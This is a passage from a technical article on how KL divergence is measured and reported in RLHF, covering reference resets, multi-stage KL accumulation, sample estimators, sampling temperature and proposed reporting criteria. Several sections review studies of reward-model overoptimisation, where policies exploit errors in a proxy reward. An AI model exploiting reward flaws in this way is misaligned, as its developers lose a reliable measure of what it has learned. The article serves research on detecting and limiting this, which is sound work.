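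With PPO, aligning first did better on reward, targeting and recall, averaged over three seeds. With DPO, it did better on reward and targeting, but distilling first had slightly higher recall. The researchers chose checkpoints from before the policies began to repeat a few high-reward texts, so the result is not simply due to that repetition.

The evidence supports aligning first in this setting, but it does not show that the reference was the cause. The align-first pipeline also trained a larger model, which may learn the target more easily whatever its reference. Training the 135-million-parameter model with the 360-million-parameter one as its reference would help separate the two explanations. Cha and Cho acknowledge that the models were small, the reward was free of noise, and every text began from the single prompt "The". The KL penalty was also strong, and a weaker one would make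 it easier to recover a rare behaviour. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the KL constraint generally improved DPO's chat results until the constraint became too weak.

Distillation's loss of coverage also affects reported KL, although a broad model can be a good training reference without being the right reporting baseline. Suppose an aligned policy shows a wanted behaviour in 20% of its responses, while the broad model showed it in 2% and the distilled model in 0.01%. The behaviour contributes 0.2 × ln(10) = 0.46 nats to KL from the broad model and 0.2 × ln(2,000) = 1.52 nats to KL from the distilled one. If KL were measured from each pipeline's own training reference, the same behaviour's contribution would be about 1 nat higher for the distil-first pipeline. Measuring both final models from the 360-million-parameter model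 would remove this difference.

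## How KL accumulates over several stages

Every reference reset and every new round of RLHF starts a new training stage. Adding up the KLs logged in each stage usually gives the wrong end-to-end KL. The sum can be too low or too high, depending on how the stages relate to each other.

### Stages that share a reward

Suppose a developer trains several times on the same reward r with the same penalty β, and each time uses the previous stage's final policy as both the starting policy and the training reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, the first multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second stage does the same to the result. After n stages,

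π_n(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the first policy. A single stage from π₀ with a penalty of β/n reaches exactly the same policy, which is the equivalence that Zhang and Zhang proved.

Suppose the rewards of π₀'s responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is 1. Each stage then raises the mean reward by 1 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL between two such policies is half the squared difference between their mean rewards.

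| After stage | Average reward | Stage KL | Sum of stage KLs | End-to-end KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

After four stages, the KLs of the individual stages add up to 2 nats, but the final policy's KL from the starting policy is 8 nats. With n stages, the sum underestimates the KL from the starting policy by a factor of n.

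All four policies lie on the same reward–KL frontier, the σ√(2 · KL) limit from the previous section, so training in stages gave no more reward for the same KL. But a paper that plotted the total gain of 4 against the last stage's 0.5 nats would show four times the maximum reward possible at that KL. Plotting it against the sum of the stages' KLs, 2 nats, would still show twice the possible reward. The last stage's KL should be compared with that stage's gain, which is 1.

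*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference model as a way to control how far the policy drifts over several iterations. A fixed reference limits each iteration's KL divergence from the first policy, while a reference updated at each iteration limits only the divergence between consecutive policies.

### When the sum is too high

The change-of-baseline identity shows where the error comes from. For two stages,

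KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + KL(π₁‖π₀) + change in the average of log(π₁/π₀) during stage 2.

The log-ratio log(π₁/π₀) is high for responses that the first stage made more likely. If the second stage shifts the model further in the same direction, the average log-ratio over the model's responses rises, and the sum of the stage KLs is lower than the end-to-end KL. In the normal-distribution example, the second stage raises this average by 1, so the end-to-end KL is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 nats.

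If the second stage partly undoes the first, adding the stage KLs overstates the end-to-end KL. In the three-answer example, the SFT model is 0.63 nats from the pretrained model, and policy P is 0.31 nats from the SFT model, for a total of 0.94. Measured directly, P is only 0.69 nats from the pretrained model, because SFT made answer 2 much more likely and the second stage reversed part of that increase. The error is larger for policy Q, where the second stage restored the pretrained model's preference between answers 1 and 2. Its stage KLs add up to 1.31 nats, but its end-to-end KL is 0.31.

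The sum is exact when the second stage leaves the average log-ratio unchanged. This happens, for example, when the two stages optimise rewards that are statistically independent among π₀'s responses. A real pipeline might train for chat format, then helpfulness, then mathematics, and readers cannot tell from the stage KLs alone whether these stages reinforced or reversed one another.

### Adding square roots instead

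Gao and colleagues used a different rule when they extended their overoptimisation curve to iterated RLHF. They assumed that √KL, not KL, adds up across rounds, because KL in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If k rounds each cover an equal share of a total distance d = √KL, and the fitted coefficients α and β stay the same, the final gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

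Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model would therefore add βd log k to the gold reward. According to the formula, the peak would come at k times the distance and be k times as high. Gao and colleagues warn that this can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they call for tests of both assumptions.

If KL itself added up, each of four rounds could cover half the total distance instead of a quarter. The early gain αd would then double even if the new labels did nothing to reduce overoptimisation. This doubling is the same error as plotting the four-stage gain against 2 nats.

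In the normal example, the square-root rule is exact, since four times √0.5 equals √8. It works because the spread of rewards stays the same from stage to stage. When the spread narrows, as it does when a policy nears the highest possible reward, the rule overestimates the total KL. The two rounds in the two-answer example had KLs of 0.368 and 0.066 nats. Adding these gives 0.43 and the square-root rule gives 0.75, while the true end-to-end KL is 0.63.

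Best-of-n gives a larger example. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that a single sample gives a similar result. In the iterative version, the policy learns to imitate best-of-2 from an anchor model, then becomes the anchor for the next round. Taking the best of two responses from a model that already gives the best of two is the same as taking the best of four from the original, so six exact rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-64.

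Suppose a model goes through six rounds of best-of-2 sampling, which together amount to best-of-64 sampling from the original model. By the usual formula, each round has a KL of 0.19 nats from the round before, and the final result has a KL of 3.17 nats from the original model. Adding the six stage KLs gives only 1.16 nats, while adding their square roots and squaring the total gives 6.95. Neither rule can replace measuring the KL from the original model directly.

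Sessa and colleagues also tested the iterative method on a T5 model trained to summarise text. They replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps and compared the results with direct imitation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The direct runs levelled off, while the iterative runs kept improving. Both kinds of run had essentially the same trade-off between reward (as a log quantile) and KL from the original SFT model. The extra rounds moved the policy further along this frontier without raising it, as the theory predicts.

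### Keeping a tie to the first policy

Some methods combine a moving reference with a fixed one. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune image generators with a reference that follows the policy. They warn that if the reference follows too closely, drift builds up and the model can more easily exploit flaws in the reward. To limit this, they add a second KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

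*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) puts both references into the target for each stage:

π_{t+1} ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β).

Here ∝ means "proportional to", A is the advantage, and α sets the weight of the first policy. When α is zero, this is an ordinary reference reset. When α is above zero, each stage keeps only a fraction 1 − α of the change from earlier stages, so the total change has a limit. If the reward is fixed and each stage is solved exactly, the limit is the policy that a single stage from π₀ would reach with a penalty of αβ.

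In the normal example with α = 0.25, the average reward approaches 4 and the end-to-end KL approaches 8 nats as the number of stages grows. The stage KL shrinks towards zero because each new policy is almost the same as the last. After many stages, a paper that reported only the final stage's KL would give a figure near zero, even though the model is nearly 8 nats from its first policy.

### Four rounds of RLHF

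In iterated RLHF, both the policy and the reward change between stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), studies four rounds of this process. The policy was Pythia-410M, fine-tuned on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in place of a human. The researchers trained a proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. Every 300 steps, they evaluated the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions. They used eight random seeds for most settings and four for one.

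They compared three ways to start a round. The first goes back to the SFT model, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022. The second continues from the policy that the previous round produced. The third interpolates between the parameters of two models:

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · end of round k−1.

Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing from the last policy.

Starting each round from the SFT model worked best, especially when the reward model was trained on the preference data from all rounds so far. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL, though most methods improved little after the third.

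Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved every round, although their preference data were sampled the same way, so the data alone do not explain the failure. Interpolation improved on average from round to round and benefited from a larger reward model with 160 million parameters, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

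On the fourth-round plot, a policy that restarts from the SFT model begins at a KL of zero, while the continued and interpolated policies begin at a high KL because they still carry changes from the first three rounds. In the interpolation runs, the KL penalty measured divergence from the policy at the start of the current round, so it began at zero even though the policy was already far from the SFT model.

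If Wolf and colleagues had measured KL in each round from that round's starting policy, all three methods would have begun at zero. The continued policies would then have had poor gold reward at low KL, and the plot would not have shown how far earlier training had moved them. Measuring from the SFT model avoids this, but it leaves the continued policies without any fourth-round results at low KL, so the plot can compare methods only where their KL ranges overlap.

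For a restarted policy, the last-stage KL equals the end-to-end KL, and the earlier rounds affect the result only through the preference data they produced. The two can be very different for a continued policy.

The composition rule suggests one reason why continuing is risky. If each exact stage has its own reward model, the final policy is

π_n ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)/β).

When each of n stages starts from the previous stage's policy and penalizes KL from it with coefficient β, the optimal final policy is the same as a single stage would produce with the average of all n reward models and a penalty of β/n. An error in the first reward model therefore still affects the final policy, even if later reward models don't have it. If each stage instead restarts from the SFT model and penalizes KL from that, only the latest reward model affects the final policy.

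Wolf and colleagues give a different explanation, that long optimisation reduces the variety of the policy's responses and leaves later rounds little to work with. Both effects could contribute. The formula is only a rough guide to these experiments because the penalty coefficient was just 0.0001, so the rounds probably reached their step limit well before the penalty could balance the reward. The paper does not report each round's KL from the model that round started with, so it does not test the square-root rule either.

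### Resets against a weaker penalty

If the reward model stays fixed, exact reference resets should do nothing that a smaller β could not. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) tested this on four language models trained to summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of SFT responses, and a proxy reward model learned from those labels. The policies then trained against the proxy with a variant of GRPO. In the runs with resets, the current policy replaced the reference every 200 steps.

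The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold reward model preferred to the dataset's reference summaries.

| Model | SFT | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

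Resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than Pythia 2.8B reached with a fixed reference. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%, a difference too small to interpret without error ranges. Resets made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

The policies may have moved different distances from the initial model, so win rates alone cannot show whether resets did anything beyond weakening the penalty. For Pythia 1B, the researchers therefore plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model. The runs with resets did better than those with a fixed reference at every β tested.

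They also compared two runs that should have matched. One used resets and a β of 0.3, and the other used a fixed reference and a β of 0.06, which is equivalent to five exact rounds at 0.3. At step 1,200, the two had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. (Six rounds of 200 steps had finished by then, which strictly corresponds to a β of 0.05, but so small a mismatch is unlikely to explain the gap.)

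Gradually lowering β worked better than keeping it constant but still fell short of resetting the reference. With the schedule, the reference stayed fixed and the penalty in round i was β/i, so each round had the same optimum as the matching round with resets. If training had reached those optima, the two methods would have produced the same policy and the same gold reward. The gap therefore shows that the path of training mattered. It also counts against one explanation for ProRL's resets, that they help simply by stopping the KL term from dominating the loss.

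### What happened between resets

To find out why resets helped, Ackermann and colleagues tracked the proxy reward model's error during training. They sampled responses from the current Pythia 1B policy, labelled them with the gold reward model, and calculated the proxy's loss on those labels. Just after a reset, reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy's loss fell. The next round could then start from a policy whose responses the proxy scored more accurately, even without retraining.

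Their explanation is that the policy settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the proxy reward. A sharp peak in the proxy reward is more likely to be an error that the policy has exploited. They prove a link between flatness and reward accuracy, but the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas text is discrete. The proof also requires the true reward to change smoothly between similar responses. The experiments fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations.

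If the explanation is right, a round needs to continue after the reward has stopped rising. With 1,500 steps in total, longer gaps between resets generally gave more gold reward for the same KL from the initial model. Gaps of 400 steps took too much compute to use throughout, so the main experiments used 200. In the ideal theory, the number of steps would not matter once a round had reached its optimum.

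### Why the fixed baseline mattered

If resets only weakened the KL penalty, runs with resets should lie on the same curve as runs with a smaller β when KL is measured from the initial model. They lay above that curve, whereas the iterative runs of Sessa and colleagues stayed on the same curve as the direct ones. Measuring KL from the latest reference could not have distinguished these outcomes, because that KL returns to zero at every reset.

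The evidence at equal KL covers only Pythia 1B on one task, and resets were less useful elsewhere. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with an ordinary KL penalty on three sizes of Qwen2.5. With resets, the win rate went from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest model, from 27.6% to 27.1% for the middle one, and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the largest. They also repeated the whole pipeline, including SFT and reward modelling, for the middle model. Across the three versions, resets lowered the win rate by 2.8 and 0.5 points in two and raised it by 3.9 points in the third. The paper's proposed method, penalising large gradients directly, beat the KL penalty in all of these comparisons.

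### Why practice departs from the equivalence

The equivalence describes only the final optimum of each stage, which real training rarely reaches. It also assumes that the policy can represent that optimum and that the reward and prompts stay the same across stages. When a stage stops early, the result depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the path the policy has taken during training. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a reset helps by keeping the policy near the region it has just found during the next round. A scheduled β instead keeps pulling the policy towards the initial model.

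How the reference is updated can also change the end-to-end KL. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with two versions of their method, one that replaced the reference every 50 steps and one that applied a soft update like TR-DPO's at every step. Reward rose at the same rate in both, but the version with soft updates stayed much closer to the original SFT model. The composition formula could not have predicted this difference in KL.

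## Other measurement choices that change the number

Two papers can measure KL from the same checkpoint and still publish numbers that aren't directly comparable. Some of the choices below change the KL figure by a few percent, while others multiply it or reverse a ranking.

### Direction

RLHF usually uses KL(π‖ref). Papers often call this the reverse KL and KL(ref‖π) the forward KL. The forward KL is large when the policy has almost stopped giving responses that the reference gave regularly.

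Suppose the reference gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. Policy P cuts B's probability to 0.001, and policy Q raises it to 0.3.

| | KL(π‖ref) | KL(ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Policy Q | 0.15 | 0.12 |

P is closer to the reference by the first measure and three times as far away as Q by the second.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that forward KL is rare in RLHF papers because it averages over the reference's responses, while training produces samples from the policy. After training, anyone with both models can sample from either and so measure forward KL. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, used it to predict forgetting, so their values should not be plotted on the same axis as the reverse KLs in most alignment papers.

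### Per token or per response

KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so a paper can report either the total or the average per token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a KL of about 0.08 nats per token between a preference-trained model and its SFT version. At that rate, the total is 16 nats for a 200-token response and 32 nats for a 400-token response.

Two policies with the same KL per token can differ widely in KL per response if one writes longer answers. A method that increases reward by lengthening responses seems to stay close to the reference model when KL is measured per token, but far from it when KL is measured per response. The usual RLHF objective and the square-root bounds on reward both use KL per response. Per-token figures are easier to compare across tasks whose responses vary greatly in length, but readers need the average response length to convert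 them.

"Per token" also has two meanings. Suppose a policy writes two responses, of 100 and 400 tokens, and the log-ratios in each add up to 20 nats. Dividing the total of 40 nats by the total of 500 tokens gives 0.08. Averaging within each response first gives 0.2 and 0.05, for a mean of 0.125. The second method gives more weight to tokens in shorter responses.

DPO margins have the same problem, because some are measured per token and others over whole responses. Yuan's training divides each response's log-probability by its length, so a reported margin of 7, with β at 0.5, means a gap of 14 nats per token between the preferred and rejected responses. The IPO target of 5 nats in the online–offline comparison was for whole responses.

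### Whose text the models continue

A language model's next-token distribution depends on the text so far, called the prefix, so anyone who computes KL token by token has to choose where the prefixes come from. The prefixes must come from the policy to give the KL of whole responses, KL(π‖ref).

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measured KL on the reference model's text instead. Their method, MISVO, keeps the model's weights fixed. While the model answers a prompt, MISVO adds a vector to its internal state just before the output layer at each position, and adjusts these vectors to raise a reward. The researchers sampled responses from the unsteered model, computed the exact KL between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions at every position, and added up the results. They state that this sum differs from the KL of whole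 responses because it doesn't fully capture how steering changes which prefixes the model reaches.

Measuring KL on the reference's text instead of the policy's can change the total a lot, as in this example of a two-token response. The reference starts with X 90% of the time and Y 10%, while the policy starts with X 10% of the time and Y 90%, so the first token contributes 1.76 nats. After X, the two models have the same next-token distribution, but after Y their distributions are 2 nats apart. The total is 1.76 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.56 nats on the policy's text and 1.76 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.96 nats on the reference's. If the 2-nat difference came after X instead, the two totals would swap, so a measurement on the reference's text can be too low or too high.

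On reference text, KL averaged 47.5 nats for MISVO, 162.2 for steering without a penalty and 303.9 for an earlier method, AISP. The test used a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 100 prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens. The gaps are large compared with the variation between prompts, so MISVO clearly changed the model's predictions least on reference text. The figures do not establish how much the three methods would differ if KL were measured on the text each one generates.

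In the same comparison, each reward (9.60, 9.31 and 9.28) is the score of the best of the 256 responses per prompt generated over the whole search, while the KL describes the final steered model before any such selection. Plotting reward against KL would therefore pair the reward of one distribution with the KL of another.

Yuan used a third source of text, correct answers written in advance, and computed the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. On the rejected responses in the training data, the same model's log-ratio averaged −5.9 nats per token, about 70 times the size of that KL. Those responses would have little effect on a KL measured on the policy's own text, because the policy almost never generates them.

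### The prompts

Yuan's study also shows how much can depend on the choice of task. It trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about company filings, then tested it on three tasks with 160 questions each: extracting three fields from a passage, writing a tool call in a fixed format, and sorting a query into one of five categories. The table gives averages over eight training runs, all compared with the SFT model.

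| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability of the correct answer (nats per token) | KL from the SFT model (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.6 | −0.15 | 0.082 |
| Tool calls | −3.5 | −1.04 | Not measured |
| Sorting queries | −30.2 | −1.47 | Not measured |

Yuan measured KL only on extraction, where it rose from 0.022 early in training to 0.082 at the end, and warns that the drift on sorting queries may be larger. The third column supports this warning because it suggests that the model changed least on extraction, although the column is not a KL, since it covers only the correct answer and not every possible output. Quoting 0.082 as the model's KL would probably understate the change on the task that degraded most.

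Even when KL is averaged over several tasks, the result depends on how many prompts come from each. Two papers can use the same baseline and still report different KL values because one tested mostly chat prompts and the other mostly maths.

Numerical precision also affects measurements. Yuan trained with the base model's weights compressed to 4 bits and repeated some measurements with uncompressed 16-bit weights. On one type of preference pair, the average margin was 8.1 with 4-bit weights and 2.5 with 16-bit weights. On the other type, it was 4.9 and 4.0, so the order reversed. Precision probably affects KL too, because KL and margins come from the same log-probabilities, but Yuan measured KL only with 16-bit weights, so the size of the effect is unknown.

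### Estimating KL from samples

Three formulas are common for estimating KL from sampled responses. Let ρ = ref(y|x)/π(y|x), the reference's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

KL divergence can be estimated by averaging one of three quantities over samples from the policy. The first, k1, is the ordinary log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is unbiased (right on average), but a small sample can give a negative estimate. The second, k2, is never negative but is biased. The third, k3, which John Schulman popularised in a 2020 blog post, is never negative and is unbiased as long as the policy can produce everything the reference can.

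In the two-answer example with a 50/50 reference, the formulas behave very differently depending on how far the policy has moved. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for a single sample.

| Estimator | Policy gives A 0.55 (true KL 0.0050) | Policy gives A 0.9 (true KL 0.368) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0050 ± 0.0998 | 0.368 ± 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.285 ± 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

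When the policy is close to the reference, k3 is about 150 times as precise as k1. Further away, k3 has no advantage, because the policy rarely gives answer B and ρ is 5 whenever it does.

The problem can become much worse. Liu and colleagues estimated the KL of a narrow normal distribution from a wide one, using 10,000 samples in each of four runs. The true value was 1.134. The k1 estimates fell between 1.126 and 1.135, the k2 estimates between 0.86 and 0.88, and the k3 estimates between 0.66 and 0.98. Here k3 has infinite variance, and its estimates are usually too low because most samples miss the rare points where ρ is enormous.

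Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in a real language model. They used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then estimated its KL from the model before DPO on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The worst cases were negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the trained one rarely did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. They applied k3 to whole responses. Training code usually applies it to single tokens, where the ratios are less extreme, so the problem is probably milder there.

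Their own estimator also starts with a response sampled from the policy. At each position, it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, rather than only the log-ratio of the sampled token, and then sums over positions. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellisation. The estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never has higher variance than k1. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 ± 0.11, about as precise as k1 would be with twice as many responses. The models already compute these distributions to generate and score text, so the method adds little computation. Tang and colleagues had used the same calculation in their comparison of online and offline training.

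The choice between k1 and this estimator therefore matters little in a large evaluation, since both are right on average. But using k2, or using k3 far from the baseline, can change the result.

### Estimators inside the training loss

Training code also uses these formulas as penalties, but a good estimator of KL can be a bad penalty because training follows the penalty's gradient, not its value. If a programmer adds k1 directly to the loss, the reference's log-probability disappears from the gradient because it does not depend on the weights being trained, and what remains averages to zero. The penalty therefore does nothing to limit KL, even though the code computes KL correctly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, runs with this penalty were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty.

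By contrast, k2 gives a biased value, but it has the correct gradient when used as a loss on fresh samples. Liu and colleagues note that ProRL uses it. GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss, which only approximates the correct gradient, though the approximation is accurate when the policy is close to the reference. PPO subtracts k1 from the reward and treats it as a fixed number when computing gradients, which also gives the correct gradient.

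Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths with k1 or k3 either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Some runs were unstable with k1 in the loss, and training partially or completely collapsed with k3 in the reward.

A curve labelled "KL loss" in a training log may show k1, k2 or k3, and at the policy that gives A a probability of 0.9, k2 is 23% below the true KL. The same β can also lead to different KLs in two code bases that place the penalty differently. When training reuses responses from a slightly older policy, the estimate of the current policy's KL is biased unless each response is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Researchers can avoid these problems by sampling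 new responses from the saved checkpoint and estimating KL separately from training.

### Temperature and truncation

Users rarely sample from a model's unmodified probabilities. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which changes the KL divergence.

In this example, the policy gives answer A a probability of 0.9, an SFT model gives it 0.7, and each answer is a single token. The KL depends on which models the researcher samples and scores at a temperature of 0.5.

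| Responses sampled from | Probabilities used in the log-ratio | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at 1 | Both models at 1 | 0.116 |
| Policy at 0.5 | Both models at 0.5 | 0.123 |
| Policy at 0.5 | Policy at 0.5, SFT model at 1 | 0.301 |
| Policy at 0.5 | Both models at 1 | 0.235 |

The first three results are KLs between different pairs of distributions. The last is not a KL, because the responses come from one distribution and the policy's probabilities from another. This mistake is easy to make when one program generates the text and another scores it.

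Truncation has a similar effect. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. Even with no training, a model sampled this way has a positive KL from its untruncated self, up to −ln p per token. With p = 0.95, that is at most 0.051 nats per token, or about 10 nats over 200 tokens. If the researcher truncates the reference but not the policy, the KL is infinite whenever the policy can produce a token that truncation discarded.

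Reward and KL should be measured with the same sampling settings. A model can score well on a benchmark by always picking its most likely token, but that is a more extreme policy than sampling at a temperature of 1, so a KL measured at that temperature doesn't match the score.

### Three ways to trace a frontier

Researchers need policies at many different KLs to draw a reward–KL frontier, and they get them in different ways. Gao and colleagues followed single runs through training and plotted the checkpoints. Amini and colleagues trained separate models with penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. Zhu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature for LIRE, whose loss has no KL penalty to adjust. (LIRE's loss has its own temperature, which controls how sharply it separates the candidate responses during training.)

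A curve of checkpoints shows what a run achieves during training, which helps an engineer decide when to stop, while a curve of penalty strengths shows where separate runs end up. The two curves can coincide, as they did for gold reward when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, but resets and changing β schedules show that the path of training can also affect the result.

A temperature curve describes one set of weights under different sampling settings. It helps someone choosing a setting for an existing model, but it does not show what more or less training would have produced. In the exact solution, lowering β strengthens only the effect of the reward, whereas lowering the temperature also sharpens the reference model's distribution.

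Suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and only the third earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Training with a KL penalty of strength β, where exp(1/β) = 4, changes the probabilities to 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Sampling whole responses from that policy at a temperature of 0.5 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.62, at a KL of 0.44 nats from the reference. Training with a smaller β could reach the same reward at 0.41 nats. Lowering the temperature uses more KL because it increases the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses, even though they earn the same reward. A reward-KL curve made by varying the temperature can therefore fall below one made by varying β, even if both start from the same trained policy.

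The number of runs also matters, because a frontier keeps only the best points and extra runs give a method more chances at a lucky result. Amini and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train 18 models with each of two estimators of the KL gradient, one derived from k1 and their own lower-variance one. Models trained with their estimator made up 76% of the points on the combined frontier, and 95% of those below 5 nats. A gap between two published frontiers could therefore come from a difference in estimator or number of runs, even if both papers measured KL from the same model.

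## Criteria for comparing methods at equal KL

The criteria below are a new proposal. Existing checklists cover some of the same information, but none of those discussed here covers which model a KL figure was measured from.

### Choosing a baseline for the claim

Researchers should decide what they want to claim before they choose a baseline for KL. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to settle why they are running a test, then define exactly what it should measure. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, also puts objectives first. Both are about benchmark tests, but the same order makes sense for KL.

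| Claim | Baseline for KL |
|---|---|
| The policy is still close to the responses its reward model learned from | The policy whose responses trained the reward model |
| Training preserved earlier abilities | The model that had those abilities |
| Training is stable | The latest training reference |
| One method or pipeline gets more reward at the same KL | The shared checkpoint |

The first baseline does not exist for mixed datasets such as UltraFeedback, which have no single source policy. Researchers can instead label a sample of the final policy's responses and measure the reward model's error on them.

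The best-known evidence on forgetting uses KL(π₀‖π) on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the model whose abilities should be kept. A low KL on those prompts does not guarantee that the policy π is unchanged on old tasks, so papers should also report KL(π₀‖π) on old-task prompts, and should report both figures separately from the usual KL(π‖π₀).

The shared checkpoint depends on which methods a paper compares. If the paper trains the same SFT model with two preference losses, that model is the shared checkpoint. If one method adds a round of SFT first, the shared checkpoint is the model before that round. If two pipelines use different SFT data, it is usually the pretrained model.

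### What to publish

Three existing checklists include some of what a KL comparison needs. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to answer 16 questions about each paper and rejects submissions without the checklist. The older *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* covers how researchers obtained their results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) lists the minimum information needed to reproduce experiments with groups of reward models. The table shows where these checklists overlap with the proposed criteria.

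| What to publish | Similar request in an existing checklist |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoints for the reporting baseline and training reference | Afrin and Shihab (checkpoint hash, reference model); NeurIPS (version of each asset) |
| Every reference reset | — |
| Stage KLs, and end-to-end KL measured directly | — |
| Reward measured from one common zero | Afrin and Shihab (how scores were transformed) |
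| Settings that determine the KL estimate | *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* (definition of each measure); Afrin and Shihab (sampling settings) |
| Whole reward–KL curves, with variation across seeds | NeurIPS (error bars); Afrin and Shihab (tests across seeds) |
| KL from a second baseline | — |

Researchers need to record a checkpoint's hash, a code that identifies its exact version, when the experiment runs. The model's name is not enough, because the model's owner can replace the files behind the name. Afrin and Shihab ask for hashes but loaded their own models by name, and they acknowledge that they can't reconstruct the hashes afterwards.

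If the reference model was reset to the current policy during training, a paper should list the steps at which this happened. If the reference was updated gradually by mixing in the policy's weights, the paper should give the mixing weight and the update frequency. The KLs measured within each stage do not add up to the KL between the initial and final models, so researchers have to measure both.

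Researchers can put rewards on a common zero by subtracting the shared checkpoint's average reward from every policy's average, using the same prompts and reward model. As one step in correcting rewards for response length, Matrenok and colleagues also rescale them, subtracting the reference policy's mean reward on each prompt and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes easy and hard prompts comparable, but methods need to share the reference for their rescaled rewards to be comparable. A policy with an average reward of 2.0 has a rescaled reward of 2.0 if the reference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but 2.4 if the reference has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

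The settings to report are the direction of KL, whether it is per token or per response, the prompts and chat template, the number and maximum length of responses, the sampling temperature and truncation, the numerical precision, and the KL estimator. Papers often use more than one sampling setting. For example, Matrenok and colleagues sampled reference responses at a temperature of 1 without truncation, but evaluated their Llama policies at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.9. A plot that took KL from the first setting and reward from the second would combine measurements from two different distributions.

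They also found that the DPO code in the training library TRL had a bug that added an end-of-response token even when the chat template had already supplied one. If scoring code does the same, the KL total includes the log-ratio of a token that the policy never generated. Publishing the exact tokens scored would let readers catch the error.

### Curves and seeds

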